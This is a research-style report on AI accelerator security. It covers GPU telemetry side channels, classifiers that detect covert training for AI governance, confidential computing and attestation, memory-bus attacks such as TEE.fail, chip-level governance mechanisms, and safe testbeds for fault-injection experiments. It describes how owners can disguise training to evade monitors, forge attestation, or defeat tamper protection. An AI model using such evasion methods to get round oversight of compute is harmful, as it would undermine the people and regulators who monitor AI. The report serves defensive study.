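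In a test on 60 synthetic users, the attack estimated users' ages with an average error of 9.6 years when one ordinary account both sent the requests and read the power. Guessing the median age every time gave an average error of 11.3 years. In a more controlled version, where only the recurrent state differed between users, the attack's error fell to 7.8 years. The power readings leak some information about age, but this attack would rarely give a reliable answer about one person.

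A cooperating program can send a much clearer signal. In PolicySniff, Fu and colleagues used such a program to pass information to a neighbouring MIG partition through the card's power readings.

### Restricting the readings

GPU makers have restricted performance counters more than other telemetry. In 2018, researchers showed that these counters could reveal the websites a user visited, the timing of keystrokes and the structure of a neural network. NVIDIA responded by limiting the counters to administrators by default. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that newer GPUs often disable them or require administrator rights, which makes the older attacks less practical. An administrator can restore access for developers, who use the counters to find out why a program is slow, but on a shared card this also reopens the leak.

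The restriction left power, temperature and utilisation available to everyone. When Chaudhuri and colleagues reported their attack, NVIDIA replied that operators should disable telemetry for MIG and confidential computing, and said it was considering how much telemetry it could safely expose. Turning off all telemetry would also deprive a cloud company of the data it needs to manage cooling and replace failing cards.

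Less frequent readings would hide short events but not the type of work. Rahman and Tajdari distinguished training from other work with only one reading a second.

Adding noise to the readings forces an attacker to average for longer. In the earlier example, raising the random error from 1 watt to 10 watts would increase the time per secret from 1.8 hours to about a week. The operator could still use the readings to plan power and cooling, because the noise averages out over longer periods. However, noise gives little protection when one model uses many watts more than another for minutes at a time.

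Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest restricting power and temperature readings to administrators, while still showing users their utilisation and memory use and warning them if the card becomes too hot or uses too much power. These limits would stop their own attack, but figures for the whole card's utilisation or PCIe traffic could still expose a neighbour. A safer arrangement would give customers readings for their own partition only and send the full data to the operator, though it would not protect customers from a malicious operator.

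### Error counts as a warning of hammering

Operators can also use telemetry to detect attacks. A burst of corrected memory errors may be a sign of Rowhammer, but an attacker who hammers for only a short time each day may produce an error count that looks like that of an ageing card. A triple bit flip can also appear in the log as a successful correction, as it did in GPUThor.

An attacker could instead cause errors deliberately. On a shared card, the total error count does not show which customer was responsible, so the operator might blame the wrong customer or replace a healthy card. Comparing when the errors occurred with when each customer used the card would help, especially if errors recur on different cards used by the same customer.

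An attacker who takes over the host can change the error counts before the monitoring software reports them. Sending each count immediately to another machine preserves the evidence from before the takeover, but later reports from that host cannot be trusted.

### Checking what a data centre is running

Several proposals for regulating AI would require large training runs to be reported or prohibit some of them. An inspector would then need to know whether a data centre is training models or only running them. Training includes a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy per token as inference (running a finished model).

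Rahman and Tajdari recorded the nine NVML readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It detected 98.9% of the training periods and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the others. If one GPU in a hundred were training, about three-quarters of the flags would be false alarms, so an inspector would need repeated alarms or other evidence before accusing anyone.

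The researchers also tried to disguise training in 20 ways, such as slowing it down, imitating cryptocurrency mining or mixing it with inference. In one test, the evader had a copy of the classifier and switched to other work whenever the copy's output suggested training. Tactics that exploited knowledge of the classifier avoided detection up to 94% of the time. When the team retrained the classifier on some disguises and tested it on others, its accuracy averaged 92.2%. However, it detected only 43% of the hardest kind, which inserted small LoRA updates between long periods of inference.

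An owner who controls the driver may find it easier to report false readings or replay a recording of ordinary inference. Rahman and Tajdari say their method needs hardware that signs the readings and protects them from tampering. Without such hardware, the method suits a cloud company checking its customers, who do not control the host, better than it suits a regulator checking the cloud company.

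Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of an NVIDIA H200, so their measurements did not depend on the driver. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models left out of its training data. The clearest sign of training was the drop in power during the weight update, when the GPU spends most of its time moving data.

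The owner can't forge this signal in software but can change how the training runs. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises, each of which cut training speed by 28% to 69%. For each disguise, they tested a classifier trained on the other three. These classifiers caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises and 48% to 88%, depending on the model, under the fourth, diluted LoRA. Adding a rule that detects the brief drop in power during a weight update raised the diluted LoRA result to at least 98%. They designed that rule for diluted LoRA, so this result is weak evidence of how well the rule would work against a new disguise.

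The researchers chose settings that made weight updates fit within five seconds, so every training recording contained at least one complete update. If an owner updated the weights less often, a recording that short might not contain a complete update, and the inspector would have to measure for longer.

The experiment also used only one H200. To monitor a data centre, a regulator would have to install probes on many cards and stop the owner from tampering with the probes. The owner could still move the training to cards without probes, so the regulator would also need a reliable count of the hardware.

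## Confidential computing and tamper protection on accelerators

Confidential computing is meant to let customers rent a GPU while trusting only the chip makers, not the GPU's owner. Purely cryptographic methods can also compute on encrypted data, but *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) puts their overhead at two to four orders of magnitude, which rules them out for large language models. Confidential computing uses hardware protection instead and is much faster. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Apple's Private Cloud Compute among the services it will support.

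### A protected session on an NVIDIA GPU

NVIDIA publishes few details of how its confidential mode works. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed much of it by tracing the communication between the driver and an H100. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine that has sole use of the GPU. The host's processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has.

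When the GPU starts, its security processors check NVIDIA's signature on each piece of firmware before running it, so the host cannot install altered firmware. The GPU also records a hash of each component, a process called measured boot. Customers can use these hashes to reject an older version that NVIDIA signed but that has a known flaw.

The driver inside the virtual machine and a processor on the GPU then agree on a shared secret. They derive 44 keys from it, 32 of which protect the engines that copy data.

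In the next step, attestation, the GPU signs a report containing 64 measurement records. It derives the signing key from its firmware measurements and a unique secret burned into it at the factory. The customer's verifier follows a chain of five certificates back to NVIDIA, using its own copy of the last certificate so that a compromised driver cannot substitute a false one. It also checks with NVIDIA's servers whether any certificate has been revoked and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's approved values. The host's processor signs a separate statement about the virtual machine. NVIDIA advises customers to release a model's decryption key only after these checks.

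The order of session key setup and attestation may vary between GPU versions. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a GPU that releases its session keys only after attestation. On the H100, the keys exist before attestation, and successful attestation lets the user switch the GPU into its ready state.

The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver encrypts the weights and prompts and puts them in a staging buffer in ordinary host memory. The GPU fetches them, checks that nobody has changed them and decrypts them in its own protected memory. Each channel counts its messages and uses the count in the encryption, so the check fails if the host resends an old message.

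Data inside the GPU is unencrypted, and a firewall blocks access from the host. When Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's control registers from the host, 7.94% of the locations returned a non-zero value with protection off and 0.02% with it on. With protection on, 1,042 locations were still readable, and NVIDIA has not explained what most of them do. Confidential mode also disables the performance counters. When the session ends, the GPU deletes its keys and wipes its memory.

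*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) measured how confidential computing affects the performance of a B300, a Blackwell data-centre GPU. Matrix multiplication ran at 99.8% of its normal speed, but a single program could send data to the GPU at only 11 GB a second instead of 55. At those rates, a 140 GB model would take about 12 seconds to load instead of 2.5. Most of the language models tested lost 13% to 27% of their throughput, largely because the serving software made many small transfers, each with a fixed overhead. In one test, changing one scheduling setting recovered more than half of the loss. Yin and Wang both work for Phala, which sells confidential computing, and most of the figures come from single runs.

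### Encryption, access control and exclusions

| Location of the data | Protection | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| The virtual machine's memory on the host | Encryption | Addresses and, on current server processors, repeated values |
| PCIe link and staging buffer | Encryption and integrity checks for most contents | Queue positions, some completion signals, timing |
| Memory of an H100 | Access control only | Contents, to someone who can probe inside the package |
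| NVLink between Hopper GPUs | No encryption; one customer gets the whole group of GPUs | Traffic, to someone who can tap the link |
| NVLink between B300 GPUs | Encryption | Routing, which the host controls |

The last row describes a new gap, which arises when an operator divides eight B300s among several customers. The customers cannot verify the host software that sets up these groups of GPUs, or the tables that direct the groups' traffic. In a test by Yin and Wang, however, two customers with two GPUs each could see only their own GPUs.

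Sources disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes the B100 as encrypting its HBM, while Yin and Wang describe the B300 as only blocking access to it. They base this on the H100 study and on their own speed tests, in which a long chain of multiplications ran equally fast with protection on or off. The equal speed is weak evidence against encryption because a hardware encryption engine could also be fast, and a separate memory test ran 9% slower with protection on. Whether the memory is encrypted matters most for the RTX Pro 6000, a Blackwell card that also has a confidential mode. Its GDDR7 chips are outside the processor's package, so if the card does not encrypt the data in them, an attacker could probe their connections without opening a chip.

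NVIDIA's threat model covers an attacker who controls the host's software, taps the PCIe link, tries to install other firmware or moves the GPU to another machine. According to Gu and colleagues, it excludes denial of service and sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe the HBM. The GPU also depends on the host's processor, and Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks on the bus between the processor and its memory from their own threat models, so the protection does not cover an attacker who taps that bus.

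### Why encryption alone is not enough

Encryption hides a value but does not show whether someone has changed it, which is why the Jetson ran its robot model with corrupted weights. An integrity check catches such changes by storing a code with each block. Calculating the code requires a secret key, so an attacker who alters the block cannot produce a matching code.

A simple integrity check does not stop replay attacks. For example, if a developer updates a model to remove a dangerous behaviour, an attacker who saved an encrypted block of the old weights and its integrity code can restore both, and they will still match. To prevent this, the chip also needs counters that change with every write. It must keep these counters, or a summary of them, where the attacker cannot restore an old copy.

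These additions take up memory. *SoK: Analysis of Accelerator TEE Designs* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a conventional scheme that stores an 8-byte counter and an 8-byte code for every 64 bytes of data. This adds 25%, or 35 GB for a 140 GB model. The scheme suits CPUs, which read memory 64 bytes at a time, but an accelerator reading a megabyte of weights would have to fetch 16,384 counters and 16,384 codes. Using one counter and one code for the whole megabyte would take only 16 bytes, but the chip would have to recalculate the code whenever any part of the megabyte changed. This works well for weights, which rarely change, but less well for a KV cache.

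Counters and codes do not hide which addresses a program uses, so someone watching the bus could learn some of what contention attacks reveal. If a processor always encrypts the same value at the same address in the same way, an observer can also tell when that value reappears there.

The H100's link to the host has similar weaknesses. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but leaves their positions in the queue readable and changeable. A malicious host could monitor the activity and might be able to repeat, reorder or skip commands. The signals that mark the end of a memory wipe were also unprotected. The team reported these findings to NVIDIA but did not use them to steal a model or prompt. They could not fully examine the path that carries customers' data and programs, because that part of NVIDIA's software is closed-source.

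### TEE.fail and the memory bus

*TEE.fail*, disclosed by Chuang, Seto and colleagues in October 2025, is an attack on trusted execution environments (TEEs), the protected areas that confidential computing creates. It uses repeated encrypted values to steal attestation keys. The researchers recorded memory traffic with an interposer, a device that sits between a processor and a memory module. They built it from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. *TEE.fail* was the first attack of this kind on DDR5, the memory in current servers. It requires physical access to the memory slots and control of the host's operating system.

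Intel's earlier protected areas on PCs had stronger memory encryption, with integrity checks and replay protection. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave this up on servers so that it could encrypt up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB. They recovered the key behind an Intel machine's attestation statements by comparing encrypted values, even though the machine was up to date and had Intel's highest trust status. They also extracted signing keys from a program in a confidential virtual machine on a recent AMD processor. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted values from the hypervisor, but not from someone reading the memory bus.

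An attacker who has the Intel key can sign a false statement for any computer, including one with no protection. The attacker needs to open only one machine, which can be their own, to deceive customers whose work runs on other machines.

An NVIDIA GPU's attestation report proves that a genuine GPU is in confidential mode, but not which computer it is in. The customer relies on the processor's attestation to know that a protected virtual machine is using that GPU. Once the researchers could forge the processor's attestation, they could present a report from a GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own, without extracting any key from the GPU. Two applications that used software from Phala, one of them a language-model interface, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any protection.

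Two other attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had appeared a few weeks earlier, both on the older DDR4 memory (The Hacker News, 2025). WireTap also recorded traffic to steal an Intel attestation key. Battering RAM used a device costing about $50 to redirect memory addresses, which let the attacker replay old encrypted data.

AMD replied in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks are out of scope and that it plans no mitigation. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that Intel took the same position and did not assign the flaw a CVE number, the usual public identifier. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no microcode update can change the encryption engine in existing processors. NVIDIA does not appear to have published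 a fix for the borrowed GPU reports.

The researchers therefore expect bus attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Some services now check that a machine is in a known cloud data centre, or accept only processors on an approved list. Both measures make the customer rely on the operator's physical security again. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's attestation cannot supply the location, and proposes recognising an individual GPU by small differences in its timing and linking it to a place on the network.

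### How accelerator designs compare

Wang, Huang and colleagues compared 51 designs for protected computing on accelerators and sorted them by where the controlling components are.

| Location of control | Designs | Examples | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host processor | 16 | StrongBox, for Arm phone GPUs | Many leave memory unencrypted |
| Accelerator, its board or an add-on device | 31 | NVIDIA H100, Graphcore's IPU, Huawei's Ascend | Most need new hardware |
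| Both | 4 | Intel TDX Connect, AMD SEV-TIO | Both chips must support it; memory on the accelerator's board may lack encryption |

Of the 51 designs in the survey, 30 are exposed to at least one physical attack because they lack memory encryption. The H100 is not one of them, because the survey treats HBM inside the package as hard to reach.

The designs also differ in how much they depend on the host. Forty-two rely on protected areas in the CPU, as NVIDIA's does. The Graphcore and Huawei designs can work without them, so a stolen Intel key should not be enough to defeat either. TDX Connect and SEV-TIO let an approved GPU read a virtual machine's memory directly, which would remove the slow staging buffer. They would not solve the TEE.fail problem, because an attacker with a stolen key could still forge the processor's side of the attestation.

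Of the 44 accelerators on which researchers built or simulated these designs, 34 had no attestation, and only NVIDIA, Graphcore and Huawei had deployed a complete system. Without attestation, an operator could route a customer's work to an emulated device and watch it run.

Wang, Huang and colleagues also warn that checking each command separately does not protect the order of a model's layers, because an operator could rearrange commands that are all individually valid. Huawei's design protects the sequence as well. In the survey's own simulations of language models on a neural processor, full memory protection added 40% to 73% to the running time, partly because the host and accelerator protected memory in blocks of different sizes. Yin and Wang measured a much smaller slowdown on the B300, but their GPU did not have to check codes and counters for its own memory.

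### Rules that the chip enforces on its owner

Confidential computing protects a customer from the machine's owner. Some researchers want to use similar hardware to hold the owner to rules about AI, such as export controls or an international limit on training. The owner would then be the attacker, with unlimited time and possibly a government's resources.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a "guarantee processor" to each accelerator. It would monitor the accelerator's work and block anything that broke the agreed rules, such as a training run above a certain size without a signed licence. Its design would be open source so that outsiders could inspect it, and the parties to an agreement could update the rules. A tamper-protected enclosure would surround the hardware.

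Location checks would enforce rules about where chips may operate. A server at a known place sends the chip a new random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so the round-trip time sets a limit on the distance:

**maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds**

A reply after 10 milliseconds means the signing key is within 1,000 km. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. However, the check locates only the key, so an owner who extracted it could answer from an approved country while the chip ran elsewhere. TEE.fail used borrowed GPU reports for a similar deception.

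An embedded off-switch makes a chip stop unless it has permission to run. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which would check a signed licence. Every block would generate a new random number for each licence, so the owner could not reuse an old licence. Disabling one block would achieve little, but the blocks would share a design, and inducing a fault in all of them at once might be easier than altering them one by one. Anyone who stole the key used to sign licences could also keep banned chips running.

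### Tamper-evident and tamper-responding enclosures

Tamper-evident protection shows that someone has opened a device. It may be a seal, or a coating with a random pattern that an inspector photographs and later checks for changes. It does not stop the attack, and it works only if somebody inspects the device and can recognise a good forgery.

In a tamper-responding enclosure, a mesh of fine wires typically surrounds the electronics, and a circuit automatically erases the secret keys if drilling or cutting disturbs the mesh. The highest level of FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware, requires this kind of response. Manufacturers already use it in the security modules that banks use.

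Accelerators are harder to enclose because a large one gives off around a kilowatt of heat, and the enclosure has to let that heat out without leaving an opening for a probe. The tamper sensors need a battery when the power is off, and a false alarm could disable a very expensive card. Erasing a key when tampering is detected also achieves nothing if the chip can still compute without it.

Attackers have got past physical protection in other products. In 2008, a University of Cambridge team tapped card data inside two certified payment terminals with simple tools, including a paper clip. In 2010, Christopher Tarnovsky extracted secrets from a widely used security chip by opening it and probing its circuits. In 2017, a Berlin team reported that it had read an FPGA's encryption key through the back of the silicon in less than ten working days. These devices were simpler than a modern accelerator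 and had larger circuits, which makes probing easier. But a state that owned thousands of accelerators could destroy many of them while looking for a method.

### Can a chip resist a well-funded owner?

Supporters of these mechanisms do not claim they would be unbreakable. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Aarne, Fist and Withers distinguish between owners with little reason to tamper, owners who would tamper only in secret, and owners who would tamper openly. They favour introducing the mechanisms in stages, with adversarial testing before anyone relies on them against more determined owners.

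The number of chips also helps the defender. A large training run needs tens of thousands of accelerators, so an attack that takes a laboratory a week per chip would be little use. Inspections could catch a faster attack. If an owner had altered 5% of its chips and inspectors examined 100 at random, they would have a 99.4% chance of picking at least one altered chip, though they would still have to recognise the alteration.

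Sceptics doubt that attacks will stay slow and expensive. TEE.fail showed that a hobbyist could afford to tap a server's memory. A firmware flaw or a stolen licensing key could compromise every chip at once, without laboratory work on each one. NVIDIA objects to built-in kill switches for a different reason. In an August 2025 blog post, it argued that they would be a vulnerability that hackers and hostile governments could exploit.

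The strength of each case depends on the owner. Staged deployment looks workable for an owner who accepts inspections and wants to appear compliant, because the risk of detection may be enough to deter tampering. If an owner openly breaks the rules, seals and inspections no longer matter, and the chip has to resist tampering on its own. In that case the evidence favours the sceptics, since even the makers of today's confidential computing hardware exclude sophisticated physical attacks from their security guarantees.

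Little independent testing has addressed this question. Gu and colleagues tested the H100's communication with its host, Chuang and colleagues attacked the processors beside the GPU, and CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of CC* evaluated attestation and tools for H100s on Google Cloud. None of this work involved opening a GPU. No one appears to have published an independent attack on a working guarantee processor, an embedded off-switch or a tamper-responding enclosure for a data-centre accelerator.

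## Environments for testing attacks safely

Testing whether an accelerator resists an attack requires carrying out the attack, which can do damage. A safe test must not harm other users of the machine, real data and models, shared equipment, people in the room, or outsiders. The attacks described so far have crashed cards, exposed everything in their memory, used up spare memory rows and made a robot arm lunge towards a hand. If working attack code leaks from the laboratory, criminals can try it on outsiders' cards.

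More realistic tests generally carry more of these risks, so it makes sense to start by injecting faults in software and use real hardware only for what cannot be tested in software.

### From software faults to real cards

The simplest environment is an ordinary computer running a model with deliberately altered numbers. PyTorchFI, an open-source add-on for the PyTorch machine-learning library, changes chosen weights or activations while a model runs. A researcher might flip one bit in a weight, run 1,000 test images, restore the weight and try another bit. The chip works normally throughout, so the tests don't wear it out. They show how an error affects the model's answers, but not whether an attacker could cause it.

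NVBitFI, a tool from NVIDIA researchers, injects faults at the level of GPU instructions. It runs a compiled program once to count the instructions, then runs it again and alters the result of one of them. It doesn't need the source code, so researchers can use it on closed-source libraries. It can also corrupt memory addresses and loop counters, which often crashes the program. PyTorchFI does not model these faults. Neither tool reproduces a fault inside the chip's scheduler or ECC circuits.

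A chip simulator models the hardware itself, sometimes down to individual logic gates. Researchers can inject a fault into almost any part of the model and follow its effects, but detailed simulation is slow. A simulator that processes 1,000 clock cycles a second would need almost 12 days to reproduce one second of a chip running at 1 GHz. Researchers outside the manufacturer rarely have the circuit design of a commercial accelerator, so they usually work with a simplified version.

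Researchers can avoid the secrecy problem by using open accelerator designs, such as NVIDIA's NVDLA and Gemmini from the University of California, Berkeley. They can load a design onto an FPGA, add a circuit that flips a chosen signal, and record what happens around it. An FPGA running at 100 million cycles a second would take 10 seconds to reproduce one second of work by a chip running at 1 billion cycles a second. Signal delays on an FPGA differ from those on a chip manufactured from the same design, so a voltage or clock glitch on the FPGA is weak evidence of which circuit would fail first in the finished chip.

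Memory test platforms isolate the memory from the accelerator. DRAM Bender, an open platform from ETH Zurich, uses an FPGA as the memory controller, so the researcher decides when each row opens and when the memory refreshes. The researcher can then measure a chip's Rowhammer threshold without interference from a GPU's caches and scheduler, but cannot tell whether a program on a GPU could open rows fast enough to reach it. For example, researchers have caused bit flips in HBM2 chips on a test board, but the same attack might not work on a data-centre GPU.

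Answering that question requires testing a real card. On an isolated bench, the laboratory owns the cards and accepts that some will wear out. A shared testbed offers hardware that a laboratory may not be able to afford, but the testbed's owners have to protect the equipment for the next user. The costs below are rough estimates.

| Environment | What it can show | What it cannot show | Cost | Main hazards |
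|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults in software | Effects of a known error on a model | Whether an attacker can cause the error | Free tools and a computer that runs the model | Leaked lists of damaging bits |
| Chip simulator | How a circuit fault spreads | Behaviour of undisclosed circuits; long workloads | Free or expensive software; long running times | Few physical ones |
| Open design on an FPGA | Faults in a fully visible accelerator | Timing limits of a commercial chip | Hundreds to thousands of dollars; months of work | Damage to the board if testers disturb its power |
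| Memory test platform | A memory chip's own weaknesses | Whether a GPU program can exploit them | Thousands of dollars | Worn chips; heat; leaked access patterns |
| Isolated bench | Attacks on real cards and drivers | How common a weakness is, unless there are many cards | Hundreds to thousands of dollars per card | Host takeover, worn cards, heat, electric shock |
| Shared testbed | Tests on varied hardware, open to other researchers | Physical attacks, if access is only remote | Often free to academics | Harm to other users and shared equipment |

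### How well simulation predicts hardware

FATCAT provides an unusually direct comparison of simulated and physical faults. Horvath and colleagues simulated faults in their robot model, then caused similar ones with magnetic pulses. Each simulated fault replaced one of the Jetson's encrypted 16-byte memory blocks with random values. The simulation most relevant to the start-up attack corrupted 4,000 blocks in the part of the model that plans movements.

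The published percentages for the hardware attack correspond to 27 corrupted loads, of which 16 gave invalid numbers, nine gave erratic plans and two changed the plan only slightly.

| Outcome | Simulation, one corrupted block | Hardware, one to six corrupted blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid numbers | 47% | 59% |
| Erratic plan | 35% | 33% |
| Small change to the plan | 17% | 7% |
| Large change that looked like ordinary movement | 1% | None |

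The shares are similar, but the two experiments differed in several ways. If each corrupted block independently had a 47% chance of producing invalid numbers, a load with two corrupted blocks would produce them 72% of the time, and a load with three would do so 85% of the time. Loads with several corrupted blocks should therefore have failed this way more often than the simulation predicted.

The simulation chose blocks to corrupt from the whole planning part in proportion to its size, while each pulse hit whichever weights the device was copying at that moment. Horvath and colleagues had also put the coil where pulses affected relatively few blocks. They then classified each hardware load by its worst plan in eight test situations, whereas the simulation corrupted one block per plan.

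With only 27 loads, a sizeable difference could go undetected. The 95% confidence interval for invalid numbers runs from about 41% to 76%, and for erratic plans from about 19% to 52%. The simulation's predictions fall within both ranges, but quite different predictions would too.

For pulses during normal operation, the simulation correctly predicted that faults in the early layers of the language part would cause more large but ordinary-looking changes than faults in the later layers. But 52% to 66% of the plans changed by pulses in this part contained invalid numbers, compared with 19% to 36% in the simulation. Plans that changed by at least 100 degrees were less than half as common as predicted. Horvath and colleagues think that a pulse often corrupted several blocks. This could explain both differences, because an extra corrupted block can turn a wild plan into an invalid one.

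Predictions were much more accurate when the researchers knew exactly what a pulse had damaged. In tests on a small language model, pulses removed the effect of a whole weight matrix, and the researchers then set the same matrix to zero in software. In 11 of 12 cases, at least 98 of 100 answers were the same with the pulse as with the zeroed matrix. On a second model, the same fault could give different answers after a restart, because the device settled into one of a few repeatable numerical states.

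Software can predict the consequences of a known fault quite well, but it is less reliable at predicting which faults a pulse will cause, so it seems sensible to measure the faults on harmless data first and then study their consequences in software. Horvath and colleagues began similarly, by filling memory with random values and using checksums to find the corruption. Studying the consequences in software also requires fewer pulses, which reduces the risk to equipment and people.

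### Shared testbeds

SPHERE is a public testbed for security and privacy research, funded by the US National Science Foundation since October 2023. The University of Southern California (USC), Northeastern University and the University of Utah are building it over four years. USC Information Sciences Institute's *SPHERE Research Infrastructure* lists ten GPU servers, 400 embedded nodes with CPUs and GPUs, and 200 general servers. The general servers' processors support confidential computing through features such as Intel TDX and AMD SEV. About 40 more nodes have FPGA boards for network research. The 2023 plan by Mirkovic, Kocoloski and colleagues, *Security and Privacy Heterogeneous Environment for Reproducible Experimentation*, included only 16 boards.

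Researchers reserve SPHERE machines for their exclusive use and control them remotely with full administrator rights. General servers are available as virtual machines or as bare metal (without a hypervisor), according to *Enabling Reproducibility through the SPHERE Research Infrastructure* by Mirkovic, Kocoloski and Balenson. Access is free for non-profit research and teaching.

SPHERE has three network policies. Most experiments get basic internet access for downloading software. Riskier work, such as measuring the whole internet, gets wider access with automatic monitoring. The most dangerous experiments run in complete isolation.

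SPHERE also records what users do during manual experiments, so they can later turn those steps into a script. Mirkovic, Balenson and colleagues write in *SPHERE* that the platform logs the layout, configuration and execution of each experiment. A library stores finished experiments so that others can run them on the same platform, and conference committees can use it to check a paper's results.

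*SPHERE*, by Mirkovic and Balenson, lists the GPU nodes as available since April 2025 and the embedded nodes since January 2026, but the project's home page mentions only some general-purpose nodes and smart devices as open to its early users. Anyone planning a GPU study should check availability with the staff first.

These descriptions do not specify whether SPHERE permits physical probing or hammering. Remote users cannot attach a probe unless the staff make special arrangements. Hammering needs only software, so a user with a whole GPU server could probably attempt it. However, network isolation would not protect the card from wear, and the next user could receive a card with fewer spare rows. In its usage policy, DETERLab, the testbed that SPHERE replaced, asked people not to abuse or waste its shared resources. A researcher should therefore get written permission before hammering any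 memory on SPHERE.

Timing attacks between programs are a better fit. A researcher could reserve a whole GPU and run both the attacker's and the victim's programs on it, which would avoid spying on another user or putting unusual wear on the hardware. SPHERE's trusted-hardware nodes should also suit tests of attestation software that don't require tapping the memory bus.

The US Department of Energy (DOE) has AI testbeds at seven national laboratories, with a much wider range of accelerators, including systems from Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova as well as GPUs from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel. This variety would be valuable because all the published Rowhammer bit flips on GPUs come from NVIDIA cards. Some testbeds are open to outside researchers through the host laboratory, while others require a joint project.

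DOE uses these testbeds to assess hardware reliability and to red-team AI models (deliberately look for dangerous behaviour). Its public description of the testbeds does not mention fault injection or physical probing. DOE also has separate systems for open, controlled and classified work, so it could be a better place than SPHERE for a sensitive finding, if the host laboratory agreed to the experiment.

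A researcher with exclusive use of a server may still need to isolate it from the network. Chameleon, an academic testbed in the United States, leases whole servers with NVIDIA A100s. Teaching on Testbeds' *Launch and set up NVIDIA A100 40GB server* notes that Chameleon's bare-metal sites do not use security groups, the firewall rules that a cloud normally applies to each machine, so the researcher would have to restrict network access another way.

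Grid'5000, a French testbed, also lets researchers reserve GPU servers. Its *Resources Explorer* lists a 2016 server with four GeForce GTX 10-series cards, which are older than any card with published Rowhammer flips. According to the listing, the server's network connection does not support KaVLAN, the tool Grid'5000 uses to isolate an experiment's network.

### A Rowhammer study on a dedicated server

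Suppose a laboratory wants to know how often hammering causes memory errors on one model of graphics card with ECC on, and whether those errors affect a neural network. The safest arrangement is a server that the laboratory owns, with no other users. It would contain three cards for hammering and an identical fourth card as a control. If the control card also reports errors, the cause may be heat or a bad power supply.

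The server should hold nothing sensitive, because anything on it could leak. GPUBreach and GPUThor both took over the host from an ordinary program. The team would use random numbers or synthetic images as data and a public image classifier as the model. It would also install a fresh operating system and keep passwords, encryption keys and other projects' files off the machine.

For the same reason, the main safety controls have to be outside the server. A separate firewall would block all traffic except a connection to one logging machine. The server's management controller needs the same restriction, because it may have its own network port. A power switch controlled from another computer would let the team shut everything down if the server stopped responding.

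Before hammering, the team would run the server normally for several days to count the errors that occur without an attack. During the tests, it would record the time of each run, the temperature, corrected and uncorrectable errors, and every row replacement. The server would send these records to the logging machine immediately. Because a card's own error counts can be wrong, the team would also compare the memory's contents with the values it had written.

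The team should write its stop rules before the first run, when nobody is excited about a result. It might stop under any of these conditions:

- A card has used four of the eight spare rows in any bank.
- The control card reports an uncorrectable error.
- The server tries to make an unexpected network connection, or a system file changes.
- A card exceeds its temperature limit.
- The team has answered its original question.

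At the rate Lin and colleagues measured on the A6000, a bank would use its fourth spare row after about eight hours, and the first rule would then take effect.

The last rule limits how dangerous the results become. Measuring error rates does not require a working takeover of the host, so anyone who wanted to build one would need a new review. The team would also keep its access patterns and list of weak cells on an encrypted drive with few authorised users, and could publish the error rates without releasing either.

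After the tests, the team would erase the server's disks and reinstall its firmware. It should not resell worn cards, because a buyer would not know that they had lost some of their spare rows. It should not return them under warranty either, since it caused the damage deliberately. The team could keep the cards for later comparisons or have them destroyed and recycled.

Testing three cards can show that an attack works, but not that a card model is safe. If none of three randomly chosen cards produced an error, up to 63% of all such cards could still be vulnerable, at 95% confidence. Ten cards without errors would lower that limit to 26%. Both figures assume that the test always causes an error in a vulnerable card, so the true uncertainty is greater.

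### High-voltage pulses and moving robots

Electromagnetic fault injection (EMFI) adds physical dangers that a firewall can't contain. Pulse generators typically store charge at hundreds of volts and can remain dangerous after they are switched off. The coil and the exposed board should be inside an insulated box with an interlock that disables the generator when the lid opens. The team should discharge the equipment before touching it, keep people with pacemakers or similar implants away, and never let anyone work alone. A laser setup would need a closed, light-proof box to protect people's eyes.

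A pulse can also disturb nearby electronics, including the computer meant to stop the experiment. The emergency switch should therefore cut the power without relying on software.

Heat is also a problem because the coil has to be close to the chip. Horvath and colleagues replaced the Jetson Orin Nano's heatsink with an external fan. On the larger Jetson AGX Thor, they paused whenever the chip reached 90°C to let it cool. An automatic temperature cut-off would be safer, in case the fan failed while nobody was watching.

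A robot that acts on a wrong number can injure someone. The arm in FATCAT carried out the largest erratic movements in 0.5 to 0.75 seconds, which leaves a person little time to reach a stop button. One movement drove the shoulder joint into its end stop without damaging it. Twice, the arm moved to pinch one of the researchers.

The robot's software normally ended a session when a plan contained invalid numbers. For most of the experiments, Horvath and colleagues changed it to discard the bad plan and continue with the previous one. This kept the experiment running but removed an automatic stop. It would be safer to keep people out of the arm's reach behind a barrier that cuts motor power when opened, and to use a dummy hand if the experiment needs a hand in the workspace.

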